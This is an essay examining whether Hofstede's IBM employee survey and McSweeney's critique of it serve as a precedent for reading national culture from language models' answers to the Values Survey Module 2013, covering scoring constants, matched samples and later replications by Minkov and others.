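# Hofstede's IBM sample as a precedent for reading national culture from language models

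## The IBM survey and the cultural profile of a language model

Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) was a Dutch social psychologist who gave countries numerical scores for their culture. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he used questionnaires that IBM employees had filled in between about 1967 and 1973 to place 40 countries on four scales, which he called dimensions. Thousands of studies have since drawn on the scores. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given a later version of his questionnaire to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' answers with the country scores. They have often found that the models score closer to the United States than to China or Japan.

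Neither IBM's workforce nor a language model's training text was assembled to represent a nation. IBM hired the people it needed, and model developers gather text that is very unevenly spread across languages. In 2002 the British academic Brendan McSweeney objected that one company's staff cannot support claims about nations, and Hofstede replied. Whether their exchange applies to language models depends on how closely inferring national culture from a model resembles inferring it from IBM's staff.

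### Staff surveys in 66 countries

Hofstede joined IBM in 1965 and set up its personnel research department in Europe. He ran staff attitude surveys there, with questions about pay, working conditions, job security and relations with bosses and colleagues. Two rounds, in 1967–1969 and 1971–1973, collected about 117,000 questionnaires from 66 countries. Hofstede at first scored only the 40 countries with enough respondents, and later extended the scores to 50 countries and three multi-country regions. Some of the added scores were based on few respondents. According to *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (Hofstede, 2013), the score for the Arabic-speaking region comes from 79 respondents in the first round and 62 in the second, spread over seven countries.

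The respondents were an unusual group. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, describe them as mostly highly educated, well-paid, predominantly male white-collar workers. Hofstede compared employees in the same seven occupational categories across countries to avoid comparing engineers in one country with secretaries in another.

The step from employees to countries came late. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that he first tried to analyse the answers person by person, and that they made much more sense once he compared mean answers across countries. Secretaries and engineers gave different answers, but ranking the countries by the secretaries' answers produced the same order as ranking them by the engineers'. He then looked for questions whose country averages rose and fell together. Each cluster of such questions became a dimension:

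- Power distance is the degree to which the less powerful members of a society expect and accept an unequal distribution of power.
- Individualism versus collectivism separates societies with loose ties, where people look after themselves and their immediate families, from societies where people belong from birth to close groups that protect them in return for loyalty.
- Masculinity versus femininity concerns emotional gender roles. In a "masculine" society men should be tough and intent on material success and women modest and tender; in a "feminine" one both should be modest and tender.
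- Uncertainty avoidance is the degree to which people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations.

The clusters hold between country averages, so they do not necessarily hold between individuals. Applying a country's score to one of its citizens is an error that sociologists call the ecological fallacy.

Hofstede later added two more dimensions, neither of which came from the IBM survey. Long-term orientation, which sets thrift and perseverance against respect for tradition, grew out of a survey of Chinese values by the psychologist Michael Harris Bond. Indulgence versus restraint, which is how far a society lets people gratify their desires, came from Michael Minkov's analysis of the World Values Survey, which polls general populations in many countries. So when a study compares a model with a country on all six dimensions, at most four of the country's scores come from IBM staff,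 and some countries' scores on those four come from later surveys of other people.

### How answers become a score

Other researchers wanted to repeat the work, so Hofstede issued a questionnaire, the Values Survey Module (VSM), and revised it several times. The 2013 version, which most studies of language models use, has 24 scored questions, four for each dimension, and six about the respondent. Gerlach and Eriksson point out that the published country scores come from the original instrument, not the revisions, so these studies usually compare a model's answers to one questionnaire with country scores from another.

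Power distance shows how the scoring works. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), question 2 asks how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have a boss one can respect, and question 7 how important it would be for the boss to consult one about decisions. For both, 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 "of very little or no importance". Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 for never to 5 for always. Question 23 asks for agreement, from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement), with the view that organisations should at all costs avoid giving a subordinate two bosses. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, reproduce the formula that combines them:

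Power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

The term m07 is the average answer to question 7 across everyone in the sample, and likewise for the others. C is a constant. The score rises when people care little about consultation, care a lot about respecting the boss, report fear of contradicting superiors, and want a single line of command. Take two countries with invented averages:

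| Average answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 2 (a boss one can respect) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Question 7 (consultation by the boss) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Question 20 (fear of contradicting the boss) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Question 23 (avoid having two bosses) | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Before the constant C is added, country A scores 35 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.8 = 37.5 and country B scores 35 × (−0.1) + 25 × (−0.4) = −13.5. With C at 20, the scores are 57.5 and 6.5; with C at 50, they are 87.5 and 36.5. Raising C moves country B from the bottom of the scale to somewhere below the middle, even though its respondents' answers are the same. The respondents determine only the 51-point gap between the countries, which is the same in both versions.

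The other five dimensions have the same structure, with their own questions and weights. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* that researchers can choose the constants to bring scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to anchor new data to Hofstede's older scores, and that the choice doesn't affect comparisons among nations. Their masculinity formula has a weight of 25 where Luther and Brown's has 35, and this discrepancy would affect comparisons. Anchoring only works if the new study includes countries that already have scores. Hofstede's website leaves some plausible new results, such as those for Nepal and Sri Lanka, out of its main *Dimension data matrix*, and lists too little overlap with reference countries as one possible reason.

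Hofstede required matched samples, meaning groups from different countries that are alike in everything relevant except nationality. His example of a study that went wrong without them is by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who gave an Arabic translation of the 1994 questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They compared the students' average scores with the IBM scores for the Arab region and reported surprise that the two did not agree. Hofstede replied that students and IBM employees are not comparable, and that agreement would have been the real surprise. He did accept the comparison among the seven student groups as more or less valid. He thought a study of a new population would usually reproduce the differences between his country scores, but should not be expected to reproduce the scores themselves.

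### How a language model gets a profile

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, its training corpus. In post-training, developers then use example answers and human preferences to turn this first-stage model into an assistant. Both stages can affect how the model answers a values questionnaire. Masoud and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that shared a base model, one tuned for English conversation and one for Chinese. Asked about pride in one's nationality, the Chinese version answered "very proud" for every nationality they tried. The English version answered "not very proud" for Americans and gave no answer for Chinese people or Arabs.

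To get a profile, researchers ask the model the 24 questions many times, with the repeated runs taking the place of respondents, then average the answers to each question and feed the averages into the formulas. Luther and Brown collected 50 simulated surveys for every combination of model and instruction. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to its maximum so that the answers would vary as a human population's do. This did not always work. Llama 3.1 has a masculinity score of exactly 32.85 in five of its seven simulated populations, which is 35 points below the constant and could be the result of 50 identical sets of answers. Luther and Brown also reworded some questions to make sure the models would respond. A question about how often "you" feel nervous became one about "the average person", whereas IBM's employees had reported on themselves.

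Researchers can question a model in three ways, which produce different profiles from the same model. A default profile comes from a questionnaire that names no country. Luther and Brown told the model only that it was an average person answering a survey question. A country prompt adds a nationality, such as "an average person from France". Researchers can also change the prompt language, meaning the language of the questionnaire, with or without naming a country. A country prompt can change scores greatly. GPT-5's power distance score was 14.1 by default, 10.0 when answering as an American and 84.0 as a Japanese person.

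In a companion paper, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) questioned six models in English and in Simplified Chinese, with prompts that named no country, the United States or China. This made six "populations" per model and 17,280 answers. They measured the distance from a country's published scores, summed over the dimensions and the models. The distance from China was about 1,350 points when they asked in English and named no country, about 1,145 when they asked in Chinese and named no country, and about 948 when they asked in English and told the model to answer as a Chinese person. Even within one study, then, the models' measured culture depended on the language and the country in the prompt.

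Prompt language is the hardest of the three to interpret. Masoud and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for nationality, so default answers in English count as American, but English is also used in India's courts and in most scientific papers. Translation is another complication because they took their Arabic and Chinese questionnaires from Hofstede's website, whose *VSM 2013* page offers user-submitted translations "without quality control".

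The free constant causes more trouble for models than it did for countries, because researchers usually ask how far a model is from some country, which depends on absolute position. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of a system called JEV, concludes that the distance between a model's scores and a country's is not identified, meaning that the data cannot determine it, because no one has reported the constants behind the published country scores. The study's own benchmark is the difference between Hofstede's Saudi and American scores. Masoud and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by checking only whether a model ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order.

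Luther and Brown did measure absolute distance, but their results depend on the constant they chose. With their constant of 16.6, DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, had a default power distance score of 40.1, almost exactly the American score of 40, while GPT-5 was 26 points below it. With a constant of 42.5, GPT-5 would have matched the United States and DeepSeek-V3.1 would have been 26 points above it. They chose 16.6 because it puts the midpoint between their highest and lowest results at 50, so the constant depends on the populations at the extremes. The lowest result came from DeepSeek-V3 answering as a French person. Without it, the same rule would have lowered every model's power distance score by 5.8 points.

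The profiles still have some value, because the choice of constant does not affect the differences between them. But a default profile on its own is the sort of result that Hofstede told people not to interpret. The official *Values Survey Module* page allows comparisons between matched samples from two or more societies and rules out studies of a single group. A set of country prompts is closer to the intended design, since the model and the questions stay fixed and only the nationality changes, but it is much less clear whether that counts as matching.

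### When the older case would be a precedent

Both cases apply a formula to questionnaire answers from an unusual source, but this resemblance alone does not make the IBM survey a precedent. The researchers who study models must also be making the same inference as Hofstede, his defence must be available to them, and it must be liable to fail in the same way.

The inference at issue is from a source that does not represent a nation to a claim about that nation's culture. Luther and Brown come close to making it when they call the United States "the predominant culture inside these models' default answers". A narrower claim, that a model's answers resemble those of certain survey respondents, would not require this inference.

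In *Dimensions do not exist*, his reply to McSweeney, Hofstede (2002) made two arguments in his defence. He argued first that he had measured differences between national cultures, and that any set of "functionally equivalent samples" can reveal such differences. He added that his scores correlated with many kinds of data from outside IBM. The first argument relies on subtraction. If IBM's employees in countries A and B both score 10 points lower on power distance than their compatriots, each country's score is wrong, but the gap between the two scores is right. For a model, the equivalent would be a slant from the training text or from post-training that shifts its answers equally for every country it is asked to represent.

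Subtracting one country's score from another's does not remove the slant if the slant differs between the countries. If employees in A score 10 points below their compatriots and those in B score 30 points below theirs, the survey shows a gap of 51 points when the true gap is 31. The survey data alone would not reveal this error, which is why outside data matter so much to Hofstede's case. A language model could make the same kind of error if its training text about one country came from that country's own newspapers and novels, while its text about another came mainly from foreigners.

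Reading national culture from the IBM survey or from a language model involves the same three steps, from source material to a score, from the score to a nation, and from the nation to a person. The precedent may hold at one step and not at another. The first step depends on whom a payroll or a corpus samples, and on whether the answers are stable enough to average. McSweeney and Hofstede mainly disputed the second step. The third step occurs whenever someone uses a country's score to predict what one person from that country will think, or asks a model to answer in that person's place.

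## From IBM employees to nations: McSweeney's objection and Hofstede's reply

In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (*Human Relations*, January 2002), Brendan McSweeney doubted that nations have cultures of the kind Hofstede described. But much of the article is about the narrower question of whether anyone could have found such cultures in surveys of IBM's staff. Hofstede had seen an earlier version, which he called a "diatribe", and published his reply that November.

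### Five assumptions

McSweeney listed five assumptions that he thought Hofstede needed to get from IBM's employees to whole nations:

1. The people surveyed are typical of their nation, so the average answer among IBM's employees in a country is also the average in the country at large.
2. Every employee carries three lasting cultures, from the nation, the company and the occupation, and these do not influence one another. IBM's culture is the same in every subsidiary, and an occupation's culture is the same all over the world.
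3. National culture causes the differences between countries in the answers.
4. Those differences are enough to identify the dimensions of national culture.
5. A national culture is the same in every situation, so what employees answer about work also holds outside work.

All five concern generalizing from employees to a nation. McSweeney first treated the ecological fallacy in full eleven years later, in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013).

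McSweeney considered all five assumptions necessary, so he had to refute only one. Hofstede had to defend them all or show that he could do without some. He can do without the assumption that culture is the same in every situation if he limits his claims to values at work, which require no assumption about family life. The subtitle of his 1980 book was *International Differences in Work-Related Values*, which fits that limit. The 2001 edition's subtitle, *Comparing Values, Behaviors, Institutions and Organizations Across Nations*, describes a broader claim that does require an assumption about life outside work. Power distance requires one too, because Hofstede defined it for the members of a society, but all four questions in the 2013 formula are about bosses, subordinates and organisations.

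The assumption that the answers can identify the dimensions is also weaker than it looks, because a survey can only reveal dimensions that its questions touch on. IBM had its own reasons for asking about pay and bosses. The anthropologist Malcolm Chapman, in a favourable review that Hofstede quotes, noted that the questionnaire was "not expressly designed for the purpose to which it was later put". Long-term orientation turned up only when Michael Harris Bond asked different questions. Hofstede accepted that there might be more dimensions and said that candidates were "welcome to apply" if they were independent of the existing ones and correlated with related outside measures. This seems a fair answer, since missing dimensions are no evidence that the ones already listed are wrong.

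It is harder to show that culture caused the differences between countries' answers, because answers can differ for reasons that have little to do with culture. An employee who could easily find another job has less reason to fear contradicting the boss, so a labour shortage could lower a country's power distance score. The survey's translators might have used a stronger word for "afraid" in one language than in another. And because IBM ran the survey for its own management, some employees may have considered how their managers would use the results when they answered.

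On typicality, McSweeney argued that if IBM's average stands for the nation, so must the average of every other group in the country, including other companies, tennis clubs, socialist parties and fascist parties. These groups obviously don't all have the same average. The objection would be decisive if Hofstede had needed IBM's employees to be typical, but he replied that he did not.

### How many employees answered

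The 117,000 questionnaires from 66 countries averaged nearly 1,800 per country over the two rounds, but they were spread very unevenly. McSweeney counted only six countries with more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds, and fifteen with fewer than 200. In Pakistan, 37 employees answered in the first round and 70 in the second.

Hofstede had maintained that 50 respondents are enough if the sample is homogeneous, meaning that its members are alike in the respects that matter. McSweeney called this circular. A few dozen Pakistanis can represent all Pakistanis only if Pakistanis largely share a culture, and whether a country's people share a culture is one of the things the survey was supposed to test.

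The circularity matters little for random error, which comes from happening to ask one set of employees and not another. Random error depends on how many people answer and how much their answers vary. Researchers can measure that variation from the answers without assuming anything about the nation.

The 2013 formula for power distance gives a rough idea of the size of this error. Suppose that the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale, and that answers to the four questions vary independently. The standard error of the score is then about 61 points divided by the square root of the number of respondents:

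| Respondents | Standard error of the power distance score |
|---|---|
| 12 | 18 points |
| 37 | 10 points |
| 50 | 9 points |
| 70 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points |

With 50 respondents each, two countries would have to be about 24 points apart before one could be fairly confident which scored higher. So Hofstede was roughly right that 50 people are enough to tell very different countries apart, but that is too few to rank countries with similar scores.

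A larger sample does not reduce bias. A survey of IBM Pakistan employees can only estimate the average for IBM Pakistan, whether it includes fifty people or five thousand. If the company hired graduates from similar families, their answers would vary little, so the sample would pass Hofstede's test of homogeneity and the score would look precise even if the country was diverse. McSweeney's charge of circularity is sound here, because similarity among the employees can justify a small sample, but a conclusion about Pakistan requires them to resemble other Pakistanis.

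### Subtracting the company and the occupation

McSweeney wrote out the subtraction that Hofstede relied on as an equation:

(NC1 + OrC + OcC) – (NC2 + OrC + OcC) = NC1 – NC2

NC1 and NC2 are the national cultures of two countries, OrC is IBM's organisational culture and OcC is the culture of the occupation. The company and occupation terms cancel only because they are supposed to be the same in both countries. If they are not, the left-hand side comes to

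(NC1 – NC2) + (OrC1 – OrC2) + (OcC1 – OcC2)

and the survey measures this total. Nobody can tell from the total alone how much of it comes from the nations. A similar subtraction for language models would have its own terms for whatever training adds, and those would have to be equal across countries too.

McSweeney gave several reasons to think that IBM's employees were more atypical in some countries than in others. The company recruited selectively, trained its managers internationally and kept close control of its subsidiaries. Its technology was new and its managers were young. Working for an American-owned company was also much more unusual in some places than in others. Around 1970, IBM employees probably differed from the general population in every country, but more so in Pakistan than in Britain.

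Some of these reasons concern who got the job, and the equation has no term for that. Suppose IBM hired only university graduates for a certain post, and graduates made up a tenth of young adults in one country and a hundredth in another. The same hiring rule would select a far more exceptional group in the second country. Matching employees by occupation cannot correct this and may make it worse, because the more closely two groups of employees resemble each other, the more they may differ in how far they are from their own compatriots.

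The equation also assumes that the three cultures add up. A strong company culture might instead draw employees part of the way from their nation's norm towards IBM's. For example, two countries might have true power distance scores of 70 and 50, and IBM's own norm might be 30 (all three numbers are invented). If the company draws employees in both countries halfway to its norm, they score 50 and 40, which keeps the order but halves the gap. If it draws employees in the first country 60% of the way and those in the second only 10%, they score 46 and 48, which reverses the order.

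Hofstede had good evidence on the occupation term, because secretaries' and engineers' answers ranked the countries in the same order. If occupational cultures varied a lot from country to country, they would probably have varied differently for secretaries and engineers, so the two rankings should have differed. This check cannot detect anything that affected all of IBM's staff in a country alike, such as local hiring or a subsidiary's management style.

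McSweeney and Hofstede disagreed about what a later study implied for the company term. In the 1980s Hofstede and several colleagues compared 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands. McSweeney took this as a belated admission that cultures vary within a single organisation, in which case IBM would have had no single culture to subtract. Hofstede replied that he had planned the study for years as a sequel to the survey of countries. The results also support him, since the units differed only weakly in their values and strongly in what he called practices, which management can change. He concluded that shared practices rather than shared values hold a multinational like IBM together.

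If companies hardly affect their employees' values, the company term is small in every country and so varies little between subsidiaries. This answers McSweeney better than anything Hofstede said about the uniformity of IBM, though it relies on data from two countries in north-western Europe and covers only questions about values. The power distance question about fear of contradicting the boss at least partly measures how an office is run, so a subsidiary with harsh managers would score higher on it whatever its employees valued. The study also does not rule out an effect from hiring, since a company can select people with unusual values without changing anyone's values.

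### Managers, pilots and consumers

Hofstede answered the objection about relying on a single company mainly with evidence from outside it, which he complained McSweeney had not mentioned. The earliest came from IMEDE, a business school in Lausanne where Hofstede taught from 1971 to 1973 while on leave from IBM. He gave participants in his courses a 17-item questionnaire that included questions from the IBM survey. The 362 managers who answered it came from about 30 countries and worked for various private and public organisations unconnected to IBM. Their answers showed the same major differences between countries as the IBM data.

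This is close to a direct test of the subtraction. None of the managers worked for IBM, so peculiarities of its subsidiaries could not have produced the same pattern in their answers. They also all answered in English, whereas IBM had surveyed each nationality in its own language. Hofstede inferred that translation could not explain the differences between countries, which seems right. Answering in a common foreign language may even have made the managers' answers more alike, which would make the remaining differences more convincing. Researchers who give English-language country prompts to a model use much the same design.

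But 362 managers from 30 countries is only about 12 per country. By the rough calculation above, a power distance score based on 12 people would have a standard error of 18 points. A pattern across 30 countries can still show up when each country's score is that noisy, but the test could not have confirmed any particular country's score.

The managers were also an elite. They spoke English and had come to a business school in Switzerland, so they probably differed from their compatriots in much the same way as IBM's staff did. In a country with few graduates, both groups would have come from the same small part of society. Agreement between the two groups makes it unlikely that IBM's culture produced the differences between countries, but it is much weaker evidence that those differences hold for the rest of the population.

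Hofstede also cited repetitions of the survey with other groups. His 2001 edition described four large ones, each covering 15 to 32 countries, with national elites, employees of other organisations, airline pilots and consumers. Two later repetitions covered civil servants and the staff of a multinational bank. Like IBM employees, most of these groups were narrow parts of the population, and consumers come closest to a general population.

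He added that the repetitions "usually confirm most, but not all of the dimensions", and that different repetitions confirm different dimensions. Noisy studies can be expected to have this partial success even if all the dimensions are real. If all four of the IBM dimensions were real and a study had an 80% chance of detecting each one, it would detect all four only about 41% of the time. But some partial success could also be expected if one of the dimensions were an accident of the original data. To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know how often repetitions had failed to confirm each dimension, and Hofstede's reply does not include those numbers.

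### Four hundred correlations

By Hofstede's account, most of the 1980 book compares the country scores with other data. He counted about 90 significant and independent correlations in that edition and more than 400 in the 2001 edition, many of them from other researchers. The outside data included income per head, income inequality and the share of their budgets that wealthy countries spent on development aid. They also included surveys and tests from other studies, some of which used nationally representative samples.

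The correlations with representative samples are the best evidence in the reply because they alone directly compare IBM's employees with the populations those employees were supposed to represent. If how atypical the employees were had varied greatly between countries, their scores should not have correlated with surveys of the general population.

The total of 400 is harder to interpret. Chance alone cannot explain it, because at the usual 5% threshold a researcher would have to test about 8,000 correlations to get 400 significant ones by chance. But a count of significant correlations doesn't show how strong they were or how many others were not significant. The correlations may also overlap more than Hofstede's word "independent" suggests. If individualism rises with income, it will tend to correlate with everything else that rises with income, and each new such correlation adds little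 evidence. Later researchers have tested the scores against new data without relying on Hofstede's count.

Another difficulty is that income might explain the employees' answers as well as culture does. Hofstede replied that his correlations implied nothing about what caused what, and that economic, political or institutional factors often provide better explanations than culture. The title of his reply, *Dimensions do not exist*, reflects his view that dimensions are constructs, which researchers define into existence because they help to explain and predict behaviour, much as physicists infer forces from the movement of objects. He thought researchers should drop a construct that stops being useful.

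This partly answers McSweeney's objection about causes. A score that predicts how countries differ can be useful whether culture, wealth or law produced the differences. But Hofstede cannot defend the scores this way and also treat them as established measurements of national culture. He wrote that the managers at IMEDE had provided "statistical proof" that nationality accounted for a significant part of the differences in answers. Nationality includes a country's wages, laws and schools as well as its culture, and the managers' answers could not show which of these produced the differences.

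Hofstede's defense of surveys in general was weaker. He wrote that McSweeney's criticism of how he read the survey data would apply to every cross-cultural study that uses surveys or tests, including those of the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Harry Triandis. All of these studies draw conclusions from average answers, which he called ordinary statistical inference. This is a reasonable reply to the objections about causes and about what a questionnaire can reveal, which do affect most surveys, but it fails as a reply to the objection about IBM. Statistical inference supports conclusions about the population a sample was drawn from, which for Hofstede's data was IBM's staff. The World Values Survey samples general populations, so its users do not have to assume that a company's employees are typical of a nation or equally atypical in every nation.

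Hofstede's answer to the complaint that the data were old is also weak. He assumed that the dimensions had roots going back centuries, and he pointed out that he had kept only questions whose results were stable across the two survey rounds, which were about four years apart. Only the later repetitions can show whether those results are also stable over thirty years.

### Who decides what counts as matched

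McSweeney replied in the same issue of *Human Relations* with a ten-page article, *The Essentials of Scholarship* (2002), and the journal's editors declared the exchange closed.

McSweeney's argument about tennis clubs loses its force because Hofstede claimed to have measured only differences between countries. A tennis club in Karachi may be very unlike Pakistan as a whole, and one in London very unlike Britain, but the two clubs could still differ by as much as the two countries do.

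Hofstede's argument then depends on whether the samples are matched, and he offered no way to test this independently of the results. He called the IBM groups "unusually well matched". They had the same employer and similar occupations, but may have differed in social class or in how rare their education was in their own country. Samples from different countries always differ in something besides nationality, so a researcher can always blame a disappointing result on a mismatch.

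Hofstede did this at least once. In the same year, Spector and Cooper (2002), in *The Pitfalls of Poor Psychometric Properties*, continued a dispute with him over the 1994 version of his questionnaire. They and several colleagues had found that its scales had poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to the questions within a scale were not strongly correlated. Hofstede replied that consistency among individuals is irrelevant to a scale meant for comparing groups, which follows from his use of country averages to build the dimensions. He also replied that their samples were poorly matched, and he may have been right about that too. But if he could discount an unfavourable result because of poor matching, favourable results from samples like IBM's deserved the same scrutiny, which he was less inclined to give them.

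The correlations with outside measures are the only real check on this problem, and they test the ranking as a whole much better than any one country's place in it. Suppose the scores of 40 countries have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.80 with some measure from representative samples. If one country that should be in the middle on both has a score that is wrong by 30 points because IBM's staff there were unusual, the correlation falls to 0.78. Nobody would notice that change, even though the error moves the country from the middle of the table to somewhere near the end. Hofstede's evidence is good enough to reject the idea that the IBM scores reflect only IBM, but not to establish that Pakistan's score is right, since it rests on 37 people in one round and 70 in the next.

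## How the IBM scores have held up, and their use to grade models

A group that does not represent its country can still produce a score that later surveys confirm. The most direct check on Hofstede's scores comes from Michael Minkov, who had written a book with Hofstede and contributed the indulgence dimension to his model. Minkov (2017), *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, drew on older data and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people randomly selected from the general population in 56 countries. MediaCom, a media company, paid for the survey, and a consultancy that taught Hofstede's model helped to organise it, so the project did not begin as an attack on him.

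### Which dimensions reappeared

Individualism held up best. Power distance seemed to Minkov to be an aspect of individualism, because collectivist countries also tend to accept hierarchy. He reworked long-term orientation as "flexibility versus monumentalism", which contrasts an adaptable self with a proud and constant one, and found that it predicted national differences in educational achievement better than any other dimension.

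Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity did not hold up. The questions meant to measure uncertainty avoidance did not correlate with each other, and Hofstede's scores for it did not predict trust, xenophobia, innovation or how much people valued a secure job. Masculinity had a more basic problem, because Hofstede's scale treats "masculine" and "feminine" job goals as opposites, but countries whose people valued one kind tended to value the other too. Masculinity also did not predict foreign aid, one of the outside measures Hofstede had cited against McSweeney. Minkov concluded that both dimensions were "apparently misleading artifacts of Hofstede's IBM data set".

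*A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021) tested a defence still open to Hofstede's defenders, that his dimensions concerned work and a survey about life in general was bound to miss them. It used data from the International Social Survey Programme, whose nationally representative surveys ask about job goals and stress at work, much as IBM's did. Among more than 50,000 respondents in 47 countries, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity again did not appear, though Minkov's versions of individualism and long-term orientation did.

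Other researchers reached results similar to Minkov's, which matters because he had a replacement model of his own. Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, pooled the World Values Survey (WVS) with its European counterpart, covering 495,011 people in 110 countries between 1981 and 2014. Of 237 questions about attitudes, they found 26 whose country averages correlated at 0.5 or more with one of Hofstede's dimensions. They could use 15 of these across all the survey rounds, and these formed three groups.

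| Hofstede's dimension | 56-country survey | WVS and European data |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Confirmed with new questions | Confirmed |
| Power distance | Merged with individualism | Merged with individualism |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Not confirmed | Partly confirmed, as distrust |
| Masculinity | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Long-term orientation | Redefined | Merged with indulgence |
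| Indulgence | Left out of the revised model | Merged with long-term orientation |

Power distance and individualism already overlapped in Hofstede's own scores. Beugelsdijk and Welzel ran a factor analysis, which looks for scores that vary together, on his six sets of country scores. The two dimensions had loadings of 0.85 and −0.87 on the same factor, so countries that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Hofstede knew this but kept them separate because he thought they were different concepts. That choice is defensible in a theory, but if a language model matches a country on both dimensions, the two matches are closer to one result than to two independent ones.

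The two projects reached different results on uncertainty avoidance. Beugelsdijk and Welzel found that countries with high scores had less confidence in politics (a correlation of 0.56) and in the justice system (0.61), whereas Minkov found no link with trust. This may be partly because Minkov wanted predictions to hold after controlling for other differences between countries. Hofstede defined uncertainty avoidance in terms of feeling threatened by ambiguity, which is quite different from distrusting institutions.

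The result for individualism is the best support the IBM data have received. Hofstede asked about things like personal time, training and physical working conditions, while Minkov's survey asked people whether they followed religious rules strictly, liked being the boss, wanted fame and arrived on time. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) reports that the old and new scores still correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries. If the original scores reflected only IBM, it is hard to see why they would agree this well with scores from different questions, put to different people more than forty years later.

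Even with a correlation of 0.75, the scores can be badly wrong about particular countries. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, about 23% of country pairs are in opposite orders in the two sets. Some of the disagreements are what we would expect if McSweeney is right. Hofstede's scores made India more individualist than Greece or Argentina, but the newer scores do not. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that a middle-class person is about average in France but belongs to roughly the top 5% in India, so IBM's staff were probably much less typical of India than of France.

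The Culture Factor, a consultancy formerly called Hofstede Insights, has replaced Hofstede's individualism scores on its website with Minkov's. It acknowledges on its *Frequently asked questions* page that even the original American score "may have been too high", because IBM's American respondents were mostly white and white Americans still score as more individualist than Hispanic Americans.

### Repetitions, age groups and strikes

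The meta-analyses are more favourable to Hofstede. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2012), in *Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions*, combined 451 studies with over half a million participants from 49 countries and regions, and calculated separate country scores for different decades. According to Gerlach and Eriksson, the results matched Hofstede's original differences between countries fairly closely, though the match weakened over time. They also pass on a reviewer's warning that results unlike Hofstede's may have been harder to publish. Taras and colleagues included unpublished studies where they could, but did not test for this bias.

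Cultural change is one possible reason for the weakening match. Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn examined it in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* (2015) by rebuilding the dimensions from WVS questions and comparing two generations within each country. The younger generation was more individualist, more indulgent and less tolerant of power distance almost everywhere, but the countries' relative positions barely changed. If that is right, the weakening match may be due more to changes in the questionnaires than to changes in the countries.

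In 2020, Beugelsdijk and colleagues objected to some readers' view that the study showed the old scores were still accurate. They called the scores "certainly outdated" but thought that researchers could still learn from the distances between countries. They had rebuilt the dimensions from WVS questions, so their study showed that differences between countries last, but not that IBM's survey had measured those differences correctly. If India's score was too high in 1970, the score would still be too high after decades of cultural stability.

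McSweeney also tested the scores by checking a prediction. Hofstede had written in several books that people in masculine countries such as Ireland, Britain and the United States like to settle industrial conflicts by "a good fight", while people in the feminine Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark prefer compromise. In *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little*, McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016) compared this claim with the working days lost to labour disputes per thousand employees. Denmark lost the most of the six countries in both 1996–2000 and 2001–2005. In a wider comparison of sixteen countries, Japan, the second most masculine country in Hofstede's index, lost about one day per thousand employees a year in the first period and none in the second, while feminine Spain lost more than 180 in both.

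McSweeney and colleagues counted how many countries had exactly the predicted rank, and found 3 matches out of 32 for masculinity and 5 out of 32 for power distance. This test is too strict, since a useful predictor could get every rank slightly wrong. Rank correlation is a fairer test, and Hofstede's claims imply clearly positive correlations between his scores and days lost. But in their figures for the whole decade, the correlation across the sixteen countries is about −0.18 for masculinity and −0.21 for power distance. With so few countries, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

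Strikes also depend on labour law and the strength of unions, as McSweeney and colleagues say, so one failed prediction about them would not be enough to reject a dimension. But the masculinity dimension did not appear in two large surveys either. The strike prediction was also Hofstede's own example, and he kept it through several editions without giving figures.

### When people answer the 2013 questionnaire

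For studies of language models, how well the 2013 questionnaire has performed with human respondents matters more than how well the IBM questions have. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of the questionnaire's six scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries, about four-fifths of them students.

They first asked whether the four questions in each scale measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

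alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Researchers generally want an alpha of at least 0.70. Hofstede's original power distance scale had three questions and an alpha of 0.84, which corresponds to an average correlation between questions of about 0.64. The 2013 scale had an alpha of −0.71, or an average correlation of about −0.12, so a country with a high average on one question tended to be slightly low on the others. The 2013 scales for individualism and indulgence had alphas of 0.04 and 0.31.

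Hofstede's replies to Spector and Cooper, about analyzing individuals and about poorly matched samples, do not apply to Gerlach and Eriksson, who calculated alpha from country averages. When they repeated the analysis with only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, who are about as well matched as international samples get, alpha for power distance was still −0.34.

A scale with low alpha could nevertheless give the right country scores, which was the other part of Hofstede's defence. It did not do so in this case:

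| Scale | Correlation with the official country scores |
|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.17 |
| Individualism | 0.23 |
| Indulgence | 0.28 |

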